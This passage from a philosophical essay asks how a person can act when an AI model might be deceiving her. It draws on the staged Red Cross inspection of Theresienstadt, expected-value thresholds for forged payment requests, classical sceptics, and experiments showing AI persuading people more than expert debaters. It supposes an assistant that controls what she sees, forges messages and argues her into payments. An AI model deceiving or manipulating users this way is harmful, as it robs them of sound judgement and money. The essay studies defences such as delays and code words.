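Inspecting a place in person doesn't always help either. Theresienstadt was a ghetto and camp in the German-occupied Czech lands, from which the SS deported Jews to Auschwitz. On 23 June 1944 the Germans let three visitors inspect it. According to holocaust.cz's *Embellishment and the visit of the International Committee of the Red Cross*, they were Maurice Rossel, a delegate of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), and two Danish officials.

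Months earlier, the SS had ordered an "embellishment" of the ghetto. Prisoners planted roses and repaired the roads, and shops, cafés, a bandstand and a school appeared, though no lessons were ever held in the school. Much of the indoor work was in ground-floor rooms along the visitors' path, and the organisers checked the whole route several times in advance. To make the ghetto look less crowded, the SS deported 7,503 people to Auschwitz between 16 and 18 May, according to *Theresienstadt*, an article from the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum.

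The tour of Theresienstadt lasted about eight hours. The visitors could speak to Danish prisoners, but the SS kept them from almost everyone else. In prisoner-of-war camps, the ICRC normally insisted on private interviews because it knew that commanders could tidy up before a visit, but it did not get them here. Rossel wrote that Theresienstadt was a "final camp" from which nobody was normally sent on. That autumn the SS deported more than 18,000 people from there to Auschwitz.

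The SS didn't have to disguise the whole town, because they knew which doors the visitors would go through. Visitors who chose doors at random, as the woman did with her dice, would have been much harder to prepare for. She would have the same problem as the SS's visitors if the assistant's makers gave her a guided tour of the dam, because they would choose what she saw, even though she would see it with her own eyes.

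Historians disagree about whether Rossel was fooled. USHMM concludes that the inspectors were, partly because they expected to see people starving in the streets, as in the ghettos of occupied Poland. They were fooled even though Paul Eppstein, the prisoner whom the SS presented as the town's mayor, had a bruise under his eye. An article from the ICRC argues that Rossel saw through the performance. He repeatedly expressed astonishment in his report and noted that the camp had food unobtainable even in Prague. One of his photographs shows a concert audience looking towards the camera instead of the orchestra.

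The ICRC has an interest in this version, and people may look at a camera for many reasons. The remark about food is better evidence, because it is hard to explain if the town was what it appeared to be. But even if Rossel had doubts, his statement about deportations was false, and anyone who took the report literally would have been misled.

A week before the visit, the BBC's European service had reported that 4,000 people taken from Theresienstadt had been murdered in the gas chambers at Auschwitz-Birkenau. Someone who trusted the inspectors over the broadcast because the inspectors had been there in person would have been misled.

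### Why evidence of partial control says little about total control

Historical cases can make deception look easier to expose than it is, because historians can study only the deceptions that somebody uncovered. Experiments don't have this problem, since the researchers know who was deceived even if the participants never find out. In the Chicago experiments, most people missed a deception about something they had no reason to examine. That kind of deception might be enough to mislead the woman about one dam, but it is far less than the sceptic needs, because the participants were right about nearly everything else, including the room they were sitting in.

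The woman cannot tell from any of this how likely it is that she is under total control. Researchers could in principle place one person under total control and record the results, but they would have to be outside the deception. Even then, as with Birch's statistics about deception, she could rely on their results only if an honest account reached her. A system in total control could also show her a long history of failed deceptions to persuade her that nobody can keep one going for long. She would also expect to find such a history if no system had ever achieved total control.

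She also can't conclude much from never having heard of a confirmed case, since such a system could suppress the news. She can use the experiments to judge how easily an assistant might mislead her about the dam only if she has reason to think the assistant didn't make them up.

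## Acting when control cannot be ruled out

The woman may never find out whether her assistant is honest. She can suspend judgement about the dam for as long as she likes, but she can't avoid choosing where to sleep tonight, because if she does nothing she will sleep in her own house, below the dam.

### How earlier sceptics lived

Descartes limited his doubt to philosophical inquiry and lived by a provisional code, which he published four years before the *Meditations*. He compared himself to a man who has pulled down his house and needs lodgings until he has built a new one. He would obey the laws and customs of his country, keep its religion, and otherwise follow the most moderate opinions of the sensible people around him, judging their beliefs by their actions rather than their words. If he couldn't tell which opinion was true, he would act on the most probable. Once he had chosen a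 course, he would stick to it, as travellers lost in a forest should walk in a straight line because they will at least come out somewhere.

Some of this would help the woman, since she can see from her window whether the neighbours are packing their cars. But the opinion that seems most probable to her may be the one the assistant has been giving her. Walking in a straight line is also good advice only if nobody is arranging the forest, because someone who knew that a traveller would never turn could choose where he came out.

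Sextus Empiricus, in *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*, concedes that "we cannot remain wholly inactive" and describes a life guided by appearances. The sceptic eats when he is hungry, follows local laws and customs, and practises a trade, all without believing that things really are as they appear. He grants that honey appears sweet and leaves open whether it is. But if the woman follows appearances in this way and the wall on her screen appears dry, she stays at home, just as she would if she believed it was dry, so whoever controls the appearances can steer her as easily in either case.

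In *Of the Academical or Sceptical Philosophy*, the last section of his *Enquiry*, Hume argued that nobody could live by Pyrrhonist doubt, because people who did so steadily would stop talking and acting and would die of hunger. He thought that in practice the doubt fades when the philosopher returns to common life, and he wanted to keep only a little of it, as caution and modesty in reasoning. He was probably unfair to Sextus, since the sceptic Sextus describes does eat. Hume was right that a person can't doubt for long that she has hands, but the woman's doubt about the dam will not fade when she returns to common life, and she could act on it by driving to her cousin's.

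### Whether total control can be ignored

There is a tempting way to set aside the most extreme possibility. If a system controls everything the woman experiences, nothing she does makes any difference, so she can decide as if no such system existed. Let c be the probability of total control:

expected gain from leaving = (1 − c) × (gain if there is no total control) + c × 0

As long as c is less than 1, it affects how much better one option is than the other, but not whether leaving is better than staying. A person could therefore decide what to do without refuting the sceptic.

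The argument's weak point is that it gives her action zero value if she is being controlled. If she has lived in a simulation all her life and Chalmers is right about simulated objects, her house can flood there too. The argument largely survives this objection, because leaving has much the same value whether or not she is in a simulation, so the probability of control, c, still makes no difference to her choice. A more serious problem arises if the system is deceiving her in order to make her act. Suppose it controls all her senses, but her hand still signs real documents. She thinks she is signing for a parcel worth 50 dollars when she is signing away a house worth 300,000. She should then sign only if the chance of such a deception is below about one in 6,000.

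By that reasoning she might never accept a parcel again. But a system in total control could equally be trying to make her refuse one, for instance because it contains a warning from the engineers. If she has no idea what it is trying to make her do, she has no more reason to fear signing than refusing, and she may as well act normally. If she knows that her assistant's makers own land in the valley, she does have some idea what they want. And if they need her signature, their control isn't complete.

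### An urgent request for money

One afternoon a message arrives under her cousin's name. The cousin has found a flat outside the valley for the two of them and needs 20,000 dollars. If the woman pays now, instead of first driving over to ask, they will save 500 dollars. If the message is a fabrication, she will never see the money again. Let f be the probability that it is:

expected gain from paying now instead of after a check = 500(1 − f) − 20,000f

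The result is positive only if f is below 500/20,500, or about 2.4 per cent. She would need to be slightly more confident than she was after the honest inspectors' clean report in the first example, when her confidence was about 97.3 per cent.

She also has to consider that the sender chose the figure of 500 dollars. If the message had promised a saving of 5,000, the threshold would have risen to 20 per cent, although the message would be no more credible. The urgency is also evidence of forgery. If nine in ten forged requests demand immediate payment but only one in ten genuine requests does, the demand should raise an initial 1 per cent estimate of the chance of forgery to about 8 per cent, well over the original threshold.

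The calculation assumes that checking would expose a forgery. If she checks by replying on the same screen, she loses the 500 dollars and learns nothing, so her choice is between paying and refusing. Suppose a genuine flat would be worth 4,000 dollars to her on top of its price. She should then pay if the chance of forgery is below one in six. At a chance of one in ten, paying without checking has an expected value of 1,600 dollars. Driving to her cousin's first has an expected value of 3,150 dollars, because she gives up the discount but can't lose the 20,000. The independent channel is therefore worth 1,550 dollars to her on this decision.

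Caution can also mean acting at once. If a person receives a message that a nearby dam is failing, leaving needlessly would cost her perhaps 200 dollars for a night in a hotel, but she could die if she ignores a true warning. She should leave even if nine in ten such messages are false. The liar's dividend is most dangerous with warnings like this one, because a person who has learned to dismiss them as fakes will stay when the danger is real.

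### Whether high stakes take away knowledge

Suppose the woman puts the chance of forgery at 3 per cent, and the message is in fact genuine. The philosophers Jason Stanley, Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath defend the view, illustrated earlier by the diabetic and the orange juice, that whether she knows it is genuine can depend on what she stands to lose. Fantl and McGrath start from the idea that if a person knows something, she can rely on it in deciding what to do. If the woman knew the message was genuine, she could reason that paying now would save 500 dollars and cost nothing, so she should pay now. But with a 3 per cent chance of forgery she should not pay now, so on their view she doesn't know the message is genuine.

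If the cousin had asked for only 20 dollars and offered a saving of 5, the threshold would be 20 per cent, and the woman might well count as knowing on the same evidence.

Many philosophers find it hard to accept that what a person knows can depend on what is at stake. A neighbour who read the same message over her shoulder, with no money at risk, could know it was genuine when she did not. She would also lose her knowledge if the sum rose, and regain it if the sum fell, without learning anything about who wrote the message, so an assistant could take away what she knows just by raising the stakes.

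Critics can explain the woman's caution differently. Jessica Brown gives the example of a surgeon who knows which kidney to remove but still checks the patient's notes before cutting. It seems natural to say that the surgeon knows and should check anyway, which would mean that knowing something does not always leave a person free to act on it. Fantl and McGrath can answer that if the surgeon needs to check, we should hesitate to say that she knows. Neither side's intuition seems strong enough to settle the matter, but the woman does not need to settle it, because the 2.4 per cent threshold is the same whichever side is right.

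### Control by argument

So far the assistant has influenced her by telling her things. It could also argue with her, and it may be better at this than anyone she has met. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test so far, covering 18,978 typed conversations with 6,923 people. In most of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, talked for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI that tried to persuade them of it, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them which they were talking to. A control group talked to an AI about something neutral.

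The AI systems moved people about 14 points further than the neutral conversation did. World-championship-level debaters, who chose their issues, researched them in advance and competed for £1,000 prizes, moved people about 6 points less than the AI did. Professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers, trailed the AI by about the same amount. In a separate experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, while canvassers from a firm that had spent years fundraising for the charity raised it by 7 pence.

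The AI's advantage seems to come from quantity. It sent almost 300 words at a time in under a second, while a debater took a minute and a half to send 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly a debater's length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation, and it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with about the same amount of persuasion, and participants' suspicion that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to whether the partner had done so.

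Earlier experiments also suggest that an AI persuades mainly through facts. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports conflicting evidence on whether tailoring a message to the listener makes it more persuasive. An assistant with six years of the woman's letters may therefore gain less from them than she fears.

A shift of 14 points is large for a short conversation, but far from control over what someone thinks. The participants had volunteered, did not know the persuaders, and had little to lose by changing their minds about a policy. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. But a persuader that wants a single payment does not need a lasting effect. It only has to make the woman convinced enough to pay, as the prosecutor makes the judge convinced enough to convict, and keep her convinced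 until she has sent the money.

### Arguments she cannot answer

In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander argues that people in this position shouldn't act on an argument just because they can't answer it. He thinks most people are wise to lack what a friend of his considered a basic skill, accepting the conclusion of a valid argument. Alexander had read books of crank ancient history and found them convincing, then found the rebuttals equally convincing, and then the replies to the rebuttals. He concluded that a skilled arguer could persuade him of almost anything in a subject he didn't know, so he went along with the professional historians.

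The likelihood ratio explains why this can be rational. Suppose the assistant can find an argument the woman can't answer for 90 per cent of true conclusions and 80 per cent of false ones. Her failure to answer then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.125, which would raise her confidence in the conclusion from 50 to about 53 per cent. If she knew enough about dams that the assistant could find such an argument for only 10 per cent of false conclusions, the ratio would be 9. She therefore has good reason to follow an argument she can't answer if she knows the subject well, but very little if the assistant knows far more about it than she does.

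Sextus Empiricus gave similar advice. When someone puts forward a theory that the sceptic can't refute, the sceptic replies that the theory existed, unnoticed, before its founder was born. An opposing theory may likewise exist now, undiscovered, so he should not assent yet. But Sextus would also withhold assent from the historians' view, which Alexander falls back on. The woman can copy Alexander only if she can find out what engineers in general think without asking the assistant.

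The policy can also stop people from acting on true arguments. Coeckelbergh (2025), in *AI and Epistemic Agency*, discusses a woman who grew up among racists, believes that white people are superior, and then learns that there is no scientific evidence for this. He worries that AI could make it harder for her to change her mind, through targeted propaganda or by surrounding her with people who agree with her. Alexander's policy could have the same effect. If she can't answer the case against racism but still refuses to act on it, she keeps the beliefs she was taught first. Similarly, if an assistant has already convinced the woman below the dam that the wall is sound, the policy would lead her to keep acting on that belief even after hearing an argument against it that she couldn't answer.

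How much she loses depends on whether an AI argues better for true conclusions than for false ones. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) calls this asymmetric persuasion and cites a test in which the models of the time seemed considerably better at persuading people of true things. The 2026 results on inaccurate claims are less encouraging, but they concern individual claims in a conversation, not whether its conclusion was true. If AI does argue better for true conclusions, she loses that benefit by refusing every argument. She can reduce the loss by being strict only about what she does. For example, she might ask an engineer about an argument she can't answer, without selling the house because of it.

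### Rules fixed in advance

She could also decide some things before the assistant can argue about them. For example, she might resolve never to send more than 1,000 dollars until a day has passed and she has spoken to the recipient in person. Suppose she receives 41 requests like the one for the flat, and one is forged. The rule costs her 500 dollars on each of the 40 genuine requests and saves her 20,000 dollars on the forged one, so she breaks even at this rate of forgery and gains at any higher rate.

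This is the same threshold as before, but she no longer has to estimate the chance of forgery while someone is trying to influence her estimate. A day's delay also ends the conversation. It is less clear whether the delay weakens the persuasion, because nobody in the British experiments measured the effect after one night. Limiting the assistant to a short message every minute and a half should help, though the assistant could still be as persuasive as a championship debater.

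If she and her cousin agreed on a code word during a walk, its absence from the message about the flat would be a strong sign of forgery. Using a code word takes almost no effort and causes no delay. But the assistant sees the word when the cousin types it, so they need a new one for each use. Like the question about the funeral, the word also doesn't protect the rest of the message. Nor does it help if the cousin is genuine but the assistant has talked her into asking for the money, whereas a delay would give both women time to reconsider.

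Descartes distrusted commitments of this kind. He hoped to improve his judgement and didn't want to be bound by what he had once thought good, so he considered any promise that limited his freedom excessive, except for contracts that keep commerce secure. The woman has a reason to bind herself that he lacked, because somebody else may be changing her judgement. She can still let herself change the rule, but only after waiting a week and talking to her cousin in person. Allowing exceptions on the spot would defeat the purpose, because a good persuader will always have an argument for making one.

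Anyone who knows a rule can exploit it. If the assistant knew that she waited a day before every important step, it could hold back a warning about the dam until waiting a day would be too long. So the delay should cover payments, signatures and other things she can't undo, but not leaving the house, since she can come back in the morning. She should write the rules on paper, because the assistant could change a copy on her screen.
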